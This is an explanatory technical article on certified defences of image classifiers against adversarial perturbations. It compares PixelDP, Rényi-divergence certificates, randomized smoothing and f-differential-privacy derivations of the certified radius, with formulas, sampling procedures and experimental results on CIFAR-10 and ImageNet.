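The robustness condition applies to any scores between 0 and 1, so the designer can choose which scores to average. The main experiments averaged the softmax scores, the numbers adding up to 1 that a network normally produces. Each run can instead count as one vote for its top label, so that a label's average score is its share of the votes.

Voting gave higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two reasons. First, it widens the gap between labels. If a network gives one label 0.6 and another 0.4 in every run, the average scores are 0.6 and 0.4, but the first label receives all the votes. Second, votes allow tighter limits on the sampling error. Each vote either goes to a given label or does not, so the label's vote count follows a binomial distribution, and the Clopper-Pearson interval gives limits that depend on the observed count.

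The choice of confidence bound can make a large difference to the certified radius. Suppose a network with 10 possible labels predicts the same label in all 300 runs. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the label's true share is at least 0.90. The Clopper-Pearson interval raises this lower bound to about 0.98 and limits the true share of each other label to about 0.02. For the network built for L = 0.1, the certified radius of this prediction rises from about 0.099 to 0.137, with no change to the network or the noise.

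Yet voting made the network slightly less accurate under actual attacks. Certified accuracy depends partly on how much the defender can prove, so a method can improve the guarantee while slightly reducing accuracy under attack.

The type of noise made a smaller difference. Against 1-norm attacks, the designer can use either Laplace or Gaussian noise. In the CIFAR-10 network built for L = 0.1, Laplace noise gave higher ordinary accuracy than Gaussian noise (90.5 percent vs. 88.9 percent) and higher certified accuracy at 0.19 (73 percent vs. 65.4 percent). At L = 0.3, Gaussian noise did better by about 1.5 percentage points.

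### Accuracy under actual attacks

Lecuyer and colleagues also attacked their own networks to see how the networks performed against perturbations larger than the certified sizes. They used Carlini and Wagner's method, then among the strongest available, which follows the network's gradients to find a small perturbation that changes the label. For each experiment they attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test images.

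Noise makes the gradients erratic, so an attack may fail to find an adversarial example that exists. The researchers therefore averaged the gradients over 20 draws of noise at every step. They also checked for common signs of a faulty test. Accuracy fell to zero under large enough perturbations, the attack worked much better than random changes, and many small steps worked better than a single large one. These results suggest that the attack was working properly, though a better one might still exist.

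On ImageNet, perturbations with a 2-norm of 0.5 reduced the accuracy of the undefended network to 11 percent, while the PixelDP network built for L = 0.1 stayed above 60 percent. At a 2-norm of 1.5, the undefended network got every image wrong, while the L = 0.1 network labelled 30 percent correctly and the L = 0.3 network more than 39 percent.

The L = 0.1 network had a certified accuracy of zero at a perturbation size of 0.5, but its accuracy under the attack was over 60 percent. Its accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between the two, and a better proof could raise the certified accuracy without changing the network.

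### Comparison with adversarial training

Madry and colleagues had developed the most successful empirical defence of the time. Their method, adversarial training, attacks the training images at every step and teaches the network to label the altered versions correctly. It comes with no guarantee, but unlike most other defences, it had withstood attempts to break it.

On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the PixelDP network built for L = 0.1 was 87.0 percent accurate, and the network of Madry and colleagues was 87.3 percent accurate. Under 2-norm attacks of size up to about 1.2, PixelDP was as accurate or slightly more accurate. The attack comparison favoured PixelDP, because Madry and colleagues had trained their network against ∞-norm attacks.

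Under ∞-norm attacks, however, PixelDP was less accurate than the network of Madry and colleagues. At an attack size of 0.01, its accuracy was 69 percent, 8 percentage points lower. At 0.06, PixelDP labelled no images correctly, while the other network labelled 22 percent correctly.

PixelDP's operator can also see which predictions have a certificate. Lecuyer and colleagues measured accuracy separately on CIFAR-10 predictions with a certified radius of at least 0.05, which made up more than 60 percent of the total. These predictions were 93.9 percent accurate, and under attacks of size up to 1.1 they were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than those of Madry and colleagues' network. But this compares PixelDP's most secure predictions with all of the other network's predictions, including those on difficult images. The gap might shrink if the other network's low-confidence predictions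 were also excluded.

### Comparison with an earlier certified defence

Wong and Kolter's method proves a network's robustness by bounding each layer's effect on a perturbation, and it trains the network to make these bounds tight. They designed it for ∞-norm attacks. The largest network they had released for SVHN had two convolution layers and one more layer of 100 units.

On unaltered SVHN images, the PixelDP network was 93.1 percent accurate, compared with 79.6 percent for Wong and Kolter's network. Under 2-norm attacks of size 0.5, PixelDP's accuracy stayed above 55 percent, while the other network's fell below 20 percent. Much of this lead probably came from the larger network that PixelDP could use. Under ∞-norm attacks, PixelDP was slightly more accurate up to a size of 0.015, but at 0.03 it was less accurate than Wong and Kolter's network, at 22.8 percent compared with 32.7 percent.

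The certificates are harder to compare because they use different norms. On MNIST, Wong and Kolter certified 91.6 percent accuracy for perturbations with an ∞-norm of up to 0.1, and PixelDP certified the same accuracy for perturbations with a 2-norm of up to 0.19. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives a perturbation with a 2-norm of 2.8, so PixelDP would need a radius almost 15 times as large to cover every attack that Wong and Kolter's certificate covers. Any perturbation with a 2-norm of at most 0.1 also has an ∞-norm of at most 0.1, so Wong and Kolter's certificate guarantees a 2-norm radius of 0.1, about half of PixelDP's.

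PixelDP can in principle certify ∞-norm robustness directly, by using the sensitivity of the first layer to ∞-norm changes. But that sensitivity is hard to compute exactly, and Lecuyer and colleagues had only loose bounds, one of which multiplies the 2-norm sensitivity by the square root of the number of input values. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, this factor is about 55, and the noise would have to grow with it. They concluded that a practical ∞-norm defence would need better bounds.

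### The cost of certification

PixelDP adds very little to training time. On the researchers' hardware, one training step for the CIFAR-10 network took 0.65 seconds without the defence and at most 0.66 seconds with it. Adversarial training takes much more computation because it attacks every image at every step, and Wong and Kolter's method solves an optimisation problem at every step.

Prediction takes much more computation, because the network has to process each image many times. A single run took about 0.01 seconds, 100 runs took 0.13 seconds and 1,000 runs took 1.23 seconds. Lecuyer and colleagues found that a proper certificate typically required 300 runs, which took 0.42 seconds, or 42 times as long as an ordinary prediction. Splitting the runs across several processors saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation.

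Identifying the top label without certifying it required only about 25 runs in practice, which took roughly three times as long as an ordinary prediction. An operator who has to act on every prediction and only wants to know the minimum accuracy under attack can compute certificates once, for a set of test images, and use the 25-run procedure from then on.

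## Why did randomized smoothing certify larger radii than PixelDP?

Randomized smoothing certified larger radii because its proof calculates the exact worst-case effect of a perturbation, while PixelDP's proof overestimates it. Both methods average a network's answers over many copies of an image with Gaussian noise added. PixelDP (Lecuyer and colleagues) bounds the effect of a perturbation with two privacy parameters, ε and δ. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) obtained a larger radius by using a different measure of how far a perturbation shifts the noise distribution. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter) then found the largest radius that can be proved from the averaged answers alone. For a typical confident prediction, this radius is more than three times PixelDP's.

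To compare the three radii, suppose that noise with standard deviation σ is added directly to the pixels, and that each noisy run counts as one vote for its top label. Let p_A be the probability that a run returns the most likely label, and p_B the probability that it returns the runner-up. All three radii are proportional to σ, so they can be given as multiples of it.

### PixelDP's radius and its ceiling

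For any choice of ε, the PixelDP robustness condition holds as long as δ is below (p_A − e^(2ε)p_B)/(1 + e^ε). Substituting this value into the classical Gaussian formula gives a radius that depends only on the two probabilities and the noise:

R = max over 0 < ε ≤ 1 of σε / √(2 ln(1.25(1 + e^ε) / (p_A − e^(2ε)p_B))).

The maximum is taken only over values of ε for which p_A exceeds e^(2ε)p_B. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the best choice is ε ≈ 0.94, which allows a δ of about 0.069 and gives a radius of about 0.39σ.

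The limit on ε also produces the ceiling described earlier. Even if every noisy run returns the same label, so that p_A = 1 and p_B = 0, the radius is only about 0.57σ.

### A larger radius from Rényi divergence

Li and colleagues kept PixelDP's noise and voting but measured the effect of a perturbation with the Rényi divergence, a number that expresses how different two probability distributions are. For an order λ greater than 1, it is

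D_λ(P‖Q) = (1/(λ − 1)) · ln E_{z∼Q}[(P(z)/Q(z))^λ].

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical. Higher orders give more weight to outcomes that are much more likely under P than under Q.

Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to two inputs a distance L apart produces two distributions whose Rényi divergence of order λ is λL²/(2σ²). Running the same network on samples from both cannot increase the divergence, much as post-processing cannot weaken a privacy guarantee. A perturbation of size L can therefore make the distribution of votes diverge from the original by at most that amount.

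The next step is to work out how far the votes must move before another label can win. The cheapest way is to give the top two labels equal probability and rescale all the others by a common factor. The divergence at that point is

−ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M), where M = (½(p_A^(1−λ) + p_B^(1−λ)))^(1/(1−λ)).

M is a type of average of the two probabilities that lies closer to the smaller one. If the perturbation cannot produce this much divergence, the label cannot change. Solving for L and choosing the best order gives

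R = max over λ > 1 of σ√(−(2/λ) · ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M)).

For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the best order is about 1.47, which makes M about 0.229 and the radius about 1.03σ, more than two and a half times PixelDP's. Li and colleagues compared the two formulas numerically over the possible values of p_A and p_B. Their formula always gave the larger radius, and its radius was more than twice as large when the probabilities were far apart, which they describe as the most common case in practice.

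This radius has no upper limit, because the argument has no equivalent of the limit on ε. It is still smaller than it could be, because the divergence reduces the difference between two distributions to one number for each order. The bound therefore has to allow for changes in the votes that no shift of Gaussian noise could cause.

### The worst classifier consistent with the votes

Cohen and colleagues instead looked for the worst-case base classifier for a given perturbation. Suppose first that there are only two labels, A and B, and that the base classifier returns A on a fraction p_A of the noisy copies of an image x. An attacker adds a perturbation α, so the noisy copies cluster around x + α instead of x. The smoothed classifier still returns A if A wins more than half of the new votes. The base classifier could be any function that fits the original votes, so the proof has to cover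 the one that gives A the fewest votes after the shift.

Each possible noisy copy z has one probability density before the shift and another after it. For Gaussian noise, the new density divided by the old one is

exp((2αᵀ(z − x) − ‖α‖₂²) / (2σ²)).

Only the term αᵀ(z − x) depends on z, and it is proportional to how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. The shift makes copies far along that direction more likely and copies on the opposite side less likely.

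The worst classifier must return A on a region that has probability p_A before the shift and as little probability as possible afterwards. That region consists of the copies with the lowest density ratios. Any other region would leave out some copies with low ratios and include some with high ratios, and swapping the two groups would reduce A's votes after the shift. The same argument underlies the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which identifies the best test for telling two distributions apart.

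The copies with the lowest ratios fill a half-space, which is the region on one side of a flat boundary, here perpendicular to the attack. Along the direction of the attack, the noise is a normal variable with standard deviation σ. To contain probability p_A, the half-space must therefore extend a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) beyond x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a standard normal variable is below 1.28 with probability 0.9.

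The attack moves the centre of the noise towards the boundary by ‖α‖₂. The probability of A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖α‖₂/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖α‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If p_A is 0.9, a perturbation of size σ can reduce A's share of the votes to about 0.61 at worst, and a perturbation of size 1.28σ can reduce it to one half.

With more than two labels, the proof also needs the largest share that a rival could reach. The worst case for the runner-up is a half-space on the far side of x, in the direction of the attack. Its probability rises from p_B to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖α‖₂/σ). The top label remains ahead of every rival if

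‖α‖₂ < R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

When p_B = 1 − p_A, the formula reduces to the two-label result, σΦ⁻¹(p_A). It also holds when p_A is a lower bound on the top label's probability and p_B is an upper bound on every other label's probability. Bounds are needed because an operator can only estimate these probabilities.

### Why no larger radius follows from the votes

Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. If p_A and p_B add up to no more than 1, then for every perturbation larger than R there is a base classifier that has the stated p_A and p_B but whose smoothed label changes under that perturbation. This classifier returns A in one of the half-spaces, B in the opposite one, and other labels in any gap between them. The perturbations against which the votes guarantee robustness therefore form exactly a ball in the 2-norm.

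The result still allows a particular network to be robust beyond its certified radius. The radius is exact for a linear classifier with two labels, because smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged and R equals the distance from the image to the decision boundary. For other classifiers, R can be far too small. Suppose the input is a single number, and the base classifier returns B when the input is within 0.61σ of zero and A everywhere else. At zero, A receives about 54 percent of the votes, which gives a certified radius of only 0.1σ. The true radius is infinite, because moving the input away from zero can only increase A's share. The certificate is so small because it uses only the vote shares at zero, which don't determine the shape of the region where the base classifier returns B, so it has to hold even if that region is a half-space.

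A larger certificate for Gaussian noise therefore requires more knowledge of the base classifier, or a base classifier that votes more consistently under noise.

### The three radii compared

The table gives each radius as a multiple of σ, for predictions where all the remaining votes go to the runner-up.

| p_A | p_B | PixelDP | Rényi divergence | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
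| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 1.03 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 1.91 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.57 | 2.58 | 3.09 |

PixelDP's radius barely grows once p_A exceeds 0.99, because it is already close to its maximum. The radius from randomized smoothing grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. Gaussian noise can turn an input into any other image, so a network could return the same label with probability 1 only if it returned that label for practically every image.

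At p_A = 0.9, PixelDP can certify perturbations only up to 0.39σ, because at that size its bounds allow the top label's probability to fall from 0.9 to about 0.32 and the runner-up's to rise from 0.1 to about 0.32. With the worst half-space classifier, the same perturbation would leave the top label at about 0.81 and the runner-up at about 0.19. PixelDP's bounds are this loose because one ε and one δ have to cover every possible set of outputs, and because the classical formula requires more noise than the guarantee needs. A finer definition of privacy can avoid both problems.

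The new formula also works if the votes are replaced with the softmax scores that PixelDP usually averaged. Levine et al. and Salman et al. soon proved more generally that, for any function with values between 0 and 1, Φ⁻¹ of its average under the noise changes by at most 1/σ per unit of perturbation.

An operator could therefore recalculate the certificates of an existing PixelDP network without retraining it. In the earlier example with σ = 0.25, PixelDP certified a radius of about 0.078 from score bounds of 0.82 and 0.14. With the same bounds, the new formula gives a radius of about 0.25.

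### Prediction and certification with a finite number of runs

Cohen and colleagues wrote two sampling procedures, PREDICT for finding the smoothed classifier's label and CERTIFY for finding a radius as well.

PREDICT runs the base classifier on n noisy copies of the input and counts the votes for the two leading labels. It returns the leading label if a fair coin would be unlikely to produce so uneven a split, and otherwise it abstains. If the probability of returning a label other than the smoothed classifier's true prediction must be at most 0.001, a split of 70 votes to 30 is enough for PREDICT to return a label, but 60 to 40 is not.

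CERTIFY takes more runs and has four steps:

1. It runs the base classifier on a small number of noisy copies, 100 in the experiments, and picks the label with the most votes.
2. It runs the base classifier on a much larger number of new copies, usually 100,000, and counts the votes for that label.
3. It calculates a lower bound on p_A from this count with the Clopper-Pearson method.
4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, it returns the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise it abstains.

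The second step needs new noise because the label that won the first vote may have won partly by luck, and reusing those votes would bias the estimate upward. The Clopper-Pearson bound in the third step is the value of p_A at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability 0.001. If the chosen label wins 90,000 of 100,000 votes, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius is about 1.26σ, compared with 1.28σ if p_A were known to be exactly 0.9.

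CERTIFY bounds p_B by 1 minus the lower bound on p_A, as if all the remaining probability belonged to one rival, instead of estimating p_B separately. Cohen and colleagues found that most of the remaining votes usually went to a single runner-up. When they don't, this bound makes the radius smaller than necessary. With true probabilities of 0.8 for the top label and 0.05 for each of four others, the full formula gives 1.24σ, while the simplified one gives 0.84σ. CERTIFY also abstains if the top label has less than half of the votes, even if that label is far ahead of every other.

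The number of runs also sets a ceiling on the radius. Suppose all n runs return the same label. The Clopper-Pearson bound is then the value of p_A for which (p_A)^n = 0.001, and the radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)).

This ceiling is about 1.5σ for 100 runs, 2.5σ for 1,000, 3.2σ for 10,000 and 3.8σ for 100,000. Each tenfold increase in runs adds less than the one before. Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of 4σ takes approximately 100,000 runs, but reaching exactly 4σ takes about 218,000. The ceiling comes only from sampling, so more runs can raise it, whereas no number of runs would raise PixelDP's ceiling above 0.57σ.

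CERTIFY took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on the researchers' hardware. PREDICT took 0.15 seconds with 100 runs per ImageNet image, labelling 65 percent of images correctly and abstaining on 12 percent. With 10,000 runs, it abstained on 1 percent, but its accuracy rose only four points, to 69 percent. Most of the abstentions at 100 runs were therefore on images that the smoothed classifier would have labelled incorrectly.

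The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier's exact output, which PREDICT only estimates by sampling. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius cannot make another label win, but may bring the top two labels close to a tie, and PREDICT would then abstain much of the time. An operator who can't tolerate these abstentions could certify a smaller radius within which the top label keeps a specified lead.

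### What randomized smoothing certified in 2019

Cohen and colleagues trained three versions of ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, on ImageNet, each with a different level of noise. They ran the certification on 500 test images. The table shows the percentage of these images that each smoothed classifier labelled correctly with a certified 2-norm radius of at least the stated value. The column for a radius of 0 gives ordinary accuracy.

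| Noise σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

The best certified accuracy was 49 percent at a radius of 0.5 and 37 percent at a radius of 1.0. With only 500 images, each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Each certificate also has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, but correcting for this made almost no difference to the figures.

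The paper's summary of its best results wrongly attributes the 19 percent at radius 2.0 to the network with σ = 0.50, which has an ordinary accuracy of 57 percent. In the detailed results, that network scores 0 percent at this radius, and the 19 percent belongs to the network with σ = 1.00, whose ordinary accuracy is 44 percent. The sampling ceiling confirms this, because 100,000 runs cannot certify a radius above about 1.91 when σ is 0.50.

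The two groups' ImageNet results came from different networks, different training and different numbers of runs. To isolate the effect of the new proof, Cohen and colleagues also applied all three formulas to a single ImageNet network, with σ = 0.25. Their own exact formula gave the highest certified accuracy. The largest radius possible for this network, reached when all 100,000 runs on an image agree, is about 0.14 with PixelDP's formula, 0.81 with the Rényi formula and 0.95 with the exact one. PixelDP's formula would therefore have certified no images at a radius of 0.5, where the exact formula certified 49 percent.

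On CIFAR-10, randomized smoothing's best certified accuracy was 61 percent at a radius of 0.25, 43 percent at 0.5 and 22 percent at 1.0. Cohen and colleagues found that smoothing had higher certified accuracy than a later version of Wong and Kolter's method at all but the smallest radii when both used the same small network. They attribute this to the older method's training, which restricts the network so heavily that many of its weights become zero. With a 110-layer network, smoothing was better at every radius. However, its certificates hold with high probability, whereas the older method's are certain.

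Li and colleagues had also compared their defence with that method. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of about 0.14, their defence certified 65.6 percent of images, while the best version of the older method certified 58.7 percent. On MNIST, at a radius of 1.58, the older method certified more images (74.6 percent vs. 69.0 percent), but its ordinary accuracy was only 81.4 percent, compared with 98.9 percent for their defence.

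These radii are much larger than PixelDP's but still visually small. A perturbation with a 2-norm of 1.0 could change one pixel value by the full 255 brightness steps, 100 values by about 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by about 8 steps each.

The formula for R does not include the number of pixels, so the same radius covers a smaller visible change in a larger image. But larger images can also tolerate more noise. If a network first averages every block of four pixels, the standard deviation of the noise halves. The operator can then double σ without making the averaged image noisier, which also doubles the certified radius. The doubled radius covers only the same visible change as before, because that change, copied onto four times as many pixels, also has twice the 2-norm.

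### What smoothing kept from PixelDP

Cohen and colleagues credited Lecuyer and colleagues with proposing the technique, and explained in a footnote that they renamed it because their analysis did not involve differential privacy. The new name, randomized smoothing, describes how the technique averages the base classifier's answers over nearby noisy inputs, which smooths out small irregularities in the classifier's decisions.

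Randomized smoothing kept most of PixelDP's design. The operator still adds noise to the input, treats the network as a black box and estimates its average behaviour from repeated runs. Cohen and colleagues also kept PixelDP's use of Clopper-Pearson bounds. They added the noise directly to the pixels, whereas PixelDP's main experiments added it after the first layer, but the new formula works for either placement. If the layers before the noise have a 2-norm sensitivity of Δ, a perturbation of size L shifts the centre of the noise by at most ΔL, and the certified radius is R/Δ.

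Training with noise remained essential. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 on a 224 by 224 colour image has a typical 2-norm of about 97, almost 200 times the radius of 0.5 that the network certified for 49 percent of images. Lecuyer and colleagues had found that certified accuracy was close to zero without noise in training. Cohen and colleagues followed them in training the base classifier on noisy images, with the same σ used for certification. Training with a different σ reduced certified accuracy, and too little noise appeared to do more harm than too much.

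They also gave a theoretical reason for this training method. Ideally, training would maximise the probability that the base classifier labels a noisy copy correctly. That probability is hard to optimise directly because each vote is either right or wrong. If softmax scores replace the votes, the negative of the usual training loss on noisy images is a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability, so reducing the loss raises the bound.

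Li and colleagues used a variant called stability training, which penalizes the network when its scores on a clean image and a noisy copy differ. This raised their certified accuracy substantially. In a later version of their paper, they acknowledged that the exact formula gives larger radii than theirs, but reported that stability training generally worked better than training on noisy images. The two improvements can be combined, because the exact formula holds however the base classifier was trained.

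## Can differential privacy itself yield the larger radius?

Differential privacy can itself yield the larger radius of randomized smoothing if the guarantee covers everything an observer could learn from the noisy output, instead of reducing it to one pair (ε, δ). *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) proposed such a definition, called f-differential privacy. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) used it to derive the radius that Cohen and colleagues had found by other means.

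### Telling two inputs apart

Suppose an observer knows an image x and an altered copy x + α, sees the output of a noisy algorithm run on one of them, and has to guess which one was used. A false positive is claiming that the image was altered when it was not, and a false negative is failing to notice an alteration. An observer who never claims an alteration makes no false positives but misses every altered image.

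For each false-positive rate t, the trade-off function f(t) is the smallest false-negative rate that any observer can achieve. If the noise hides the alteration completely, the observer can only guess at random, and f(t) = 1 − t. An observer who reports an alteration 5 percent of the time then misses 95 percent of the altered images. If the outputs for the original and altered images never overlap, f(t) = 0 for every t. Most noisy algorithms fall between these extremes, and a higher curve means better privacy.

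An algorithm satisfies f-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring inputs, no observer can achieve a false-negative rate below f(t) at any false-positive rate t. The privacy parameter is therefore the function f. The idea of treating privacy as a statistical test goes back at least to Wasserman and Zhou in 2010, and Dong and colleagues later made the full trade-off between the two error rates the definition of privacy.

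### The trade-off function of Gaussian noise

Let r be the size of the perturbation in the 2-norm, and let μ = r/σ. Every coordinate of the image receives noise, but the observer needs only the component along the perturbation, because the noisy values in perpendicular directions have the same distribution for both images. The observer therefore has to distinguish between two normal variables with standard deviation 1, one with mean 0 and the other with mean μ.

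The best strategy is to claim an alteration whenever the value exceeds a threshold. A false-positive rate of t requires a threshold of Φ⁻¹(1 − t), and the value for an altered image falls below that threshold with probability

G_μ(t) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − t) − μ).

An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if its trade-off function is never below G_μ. Dong and colleagues consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. At μ = 3 there is almost no privacy left, because an observer can keep both error rates down to 7 percent.

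Group privacy is also simpler under this definition. If the guarantee is μ for one unit of change, it is kμ for k units.

### Deriving the radius

The post-processing rule applies to f-differential privacy too, so the base classifier's label is at least as private as the noisy image. An observer can use the label alone to test which of two images was the input, so the limits that f-differential privacy places on such tests also limit the label's probability.

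Take the top label A first. Suppose the observer claims an alteration whenever the label is not A. On the original image this happens with probability 1 − p_A, which is the false-positive rate. The false-negative rate is the probability that the classifier returns A on the altered image. This probability must therefore be at least

G_μ(1 − p_A) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − μ).

For the runner-up B, suppose the observer claims an alteration whenever the label is B. The false-positive rate is now p_B, and the false-negative rate is 1 minus the probability of B on the altered image. That probability can therefore be at most

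1 − G_μ(p_B) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + μ).

The other labels start with no more probability than B, so the same upper limit covers them. The prediction cannot change as long as the lower limit for A exceeds the upper limit for B. Since Φ is increasing, this means Φ⁻¹(p_A) − μ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + μ. Substituting r/σ for μ gives

r < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

which is exactly the randomized smoothing radius, or about 1.28σ if p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1.

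Lyu and colleagues prove the first part of this argument for any trade-off function, not only the Gaussian one. The prediction is safe if f(1 − p_A) > 1 − f(p_B). They also allow equality, but the two labels could then tie. The same test works for other types of noise whose trade-off function is known.

A useful certificate can come from very weak privacy. With p_A = 0.999 and p_B = 0.001, the radius is about 3.09σ, so μ is about 3.09. An observer who saw the noisy pixels could tell whether they came from the original image or the altered one about 94 percent of the time.

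### One curve or many (ε, δ) pairs

An ordinary (ε, δ) guarantee also has a trade-off function, made of straight lines:

f_{ε,δ}(t) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε·t, e^(−ε)(1 − δ − t)}.

The steep line, 1 − δ − e^ε·t, comes from applying the privacy inequality to the event that the observer claims an alteration. That event has probability t on the original image, so it has probability at most e^ε·t + δ on the altered one. The steep line is therefore a lower bound on the probability that the observer misses the alteration. The shallow line comes from applying the inequality in the opposite direction, to the event that the observer claims no alteration.

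The Gaussian trade-off function is curved, so no single pair can reproduce it. However, Gaussian noise satisfies many pairs at once. For each ε, the exact test of Balle and Wang gives the smallest valid δ, which in terms of μ is

δ(ε) = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε·Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

At μ = 1.28, for example, the noise satisfies (0, 0.48), (0.82, 0.27) and (2, 0.08). If the runner-up starts with probability 0.1, these pairs limit its new probability to about 0.58, 0.50 and 0.82 respectively. The middle pair gives the tightest limit here, but which pair is best depends on the starting probability.

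Dong and colleagues proved that the curve and the full family of pairs contain the same information. To get from the pairs to the curve, draw the lines for every pair and take the highest line at each value of t. To get from the curve to the pairs, choose an ε and slide a line with slope −e^ε upwards until it touches the curve from below. The line then meets the vertical axis at 1 − δ(ε). In symbols,

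δ(ε) = 1 + f\*(−e^ε), where f\*(y) = max over t of (yt − f(t)).

Here f\* is the convex conjugate of f. The conversion loses no information because a trade-off function is always convex, and the lines that touch a convex curve from below determine its shape. Privacy researchers call δ(ε) a privacy profile. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) points out that the other common definitions, including Rényi differential privacy, each imply both a profile and a trade-off curve.

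### Where PixelDP lost part of the radius

Since the family of pairs is equivalent to the curve, ordinary (ε, δ)-differential privacy is enough to obtain the larger radius. Take p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and a perturbation of size 1.28σ. The exact curve gives δ ≈ 0.27 for ε ≈ 0.82. The runner-up's probability can then rise to at most

0.1·e^ε + δ ≈ 0.227 + 0.273 = 0.5,

which leaves at least 0.5 for the top label. This is exactly the boundary that randomized smoothing finds. PixelDP, the defence of Lecuyer and colleagues, stops at 0.39σ for the same probabilities.

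Part of the loss in radius comes from the classical Gaussian noise formula. At 0.39σ, PixelDP uses ε ≈ 0.94, for which the classical formula gives δ ≈ 0.069. The true value is about 0.0016. Balle and Wang trace the discrepancy to two shortcuts in the classical proof. The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability densities on the two inputs. The exact δ is the probability that the privacy loss is at least ε, minus e^ε times the probability of the same outcomes on the neighbouring input. The classical proof leaves out the subtraction, which raises δ from 0.0016 to about 0.013. It then replaces the remaining probability with a simpler upper bound, which raises δ to about 0.069.

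For small ε, leaving out the subtraction makes the proof useless. With Gaussian noise, the privacy loss is normally distributed with mean μ²/2, so it is positive more than half the time. The classical argument therefore can't prove a guarantee with ε = 0 and δ below one half, even though Gaussian noise can provide one.

The rest of the loss comes from how PixelDP uses one non-negative ε to bound both labels. Its lower limit for the top label is (p_A − δ)/e^ε. With ε = 0.82 and δ = 0.27, this lets the top label fall from 0.9 to 0.28, although the runner-up can rise only to 0.5. Of the trade-off function's two lines, PixelDP uses the steep one for the runner-up and the shallow one for the top label. Both labels correspond to a false-positive rate of 0.1 in this example, where the steep line is higher and would give the top label a tighter lower limit. Using the steep line for the top label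 is equivalent to finding an upper limit on the combined probability of all the other labels and subtracting it from 1.

Another way to correct this is to allow negative values of ε. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) recovers the trade-off function from the privacy profile with

f(t) = max over all real ε of e^(−ε)(1 − δ(ε) − t).

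A negative ε is unusual in privacy work, but the inequality still makes sense. At ε = −0.82, for example, the exact δ is about 0.68. The top label's original probability of 0.9 is then at most 0.68 plus 0.44 times its new probability, so the new probability is at least 0.5.

The table shows the largest radius for p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1 with each correction, separately and together.

| Noise calculation | PixelDP's condition | Best limit for each label |
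|---|---|---|
| Classical formula, ε ≤ 1 | 0.39σ | 0.54σ |
| Exact Gaussian curve | 1.05σ | 1.28σ |

Most of the improvement in this example comes from using the exact curve. With PixelDP's condition unchanged, the best point on that curve is ε = 0 with δ = 0.4, which no version of the classical formula can give.

With more than two labels, the best value of ε can differ between the top label and the runner-up. Suppose p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.05, with the remaining votes spread over other labels. At the certified radius of 1.24σ, the steep line gives the best limit for the top label at ε ≈ 0.27 and for the runner-up at ε ≈ 1.27, so no single (ε, δ) pair gives both limits.

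### Certificates from divergences

Other general accounts measure a perturbation's effect with a divergence instead of a trade-off function. Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019) compared the two fields' definitions in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*. They call a randomised classifier robust if, for all but a fraction γ of inputs, no perturbation up to a stated size moves its output distribution by more than ε in a chosen divergence. It follows directly from the definitions that, with the Rényi divergence and γ = 0, this is the same as Rényi differential privacy for almost every input.

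The equivalence suggests that designers of defences can borrow noise mechanisms from privacy research, as PixelDP did, and Pinot and colleagues suggest that methods for testing robustness could also be adapted to test privacy. But their short note contains no experiments, and its definition of robustness does not certify a label. Even a classifier that ignores the image and picks a label at random satisfies the definition perfectly. To get a certified radius from the equivalence, one must also calculate how much divergence it would take to change the result of the vote. Li and colleagues had already done this for Gaussian noise.

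Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, made that calculation much more general. For a convex function h with h(1) = 0, they measure the difference between distributions Q and P by

D_h(Q‖P) = E_{z∼P}[h(Q(z)/P(z))].

Different choices of h give different divergences, usually called f-divergences. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) notes that this f is unrelated to the f in f-differential privacy.

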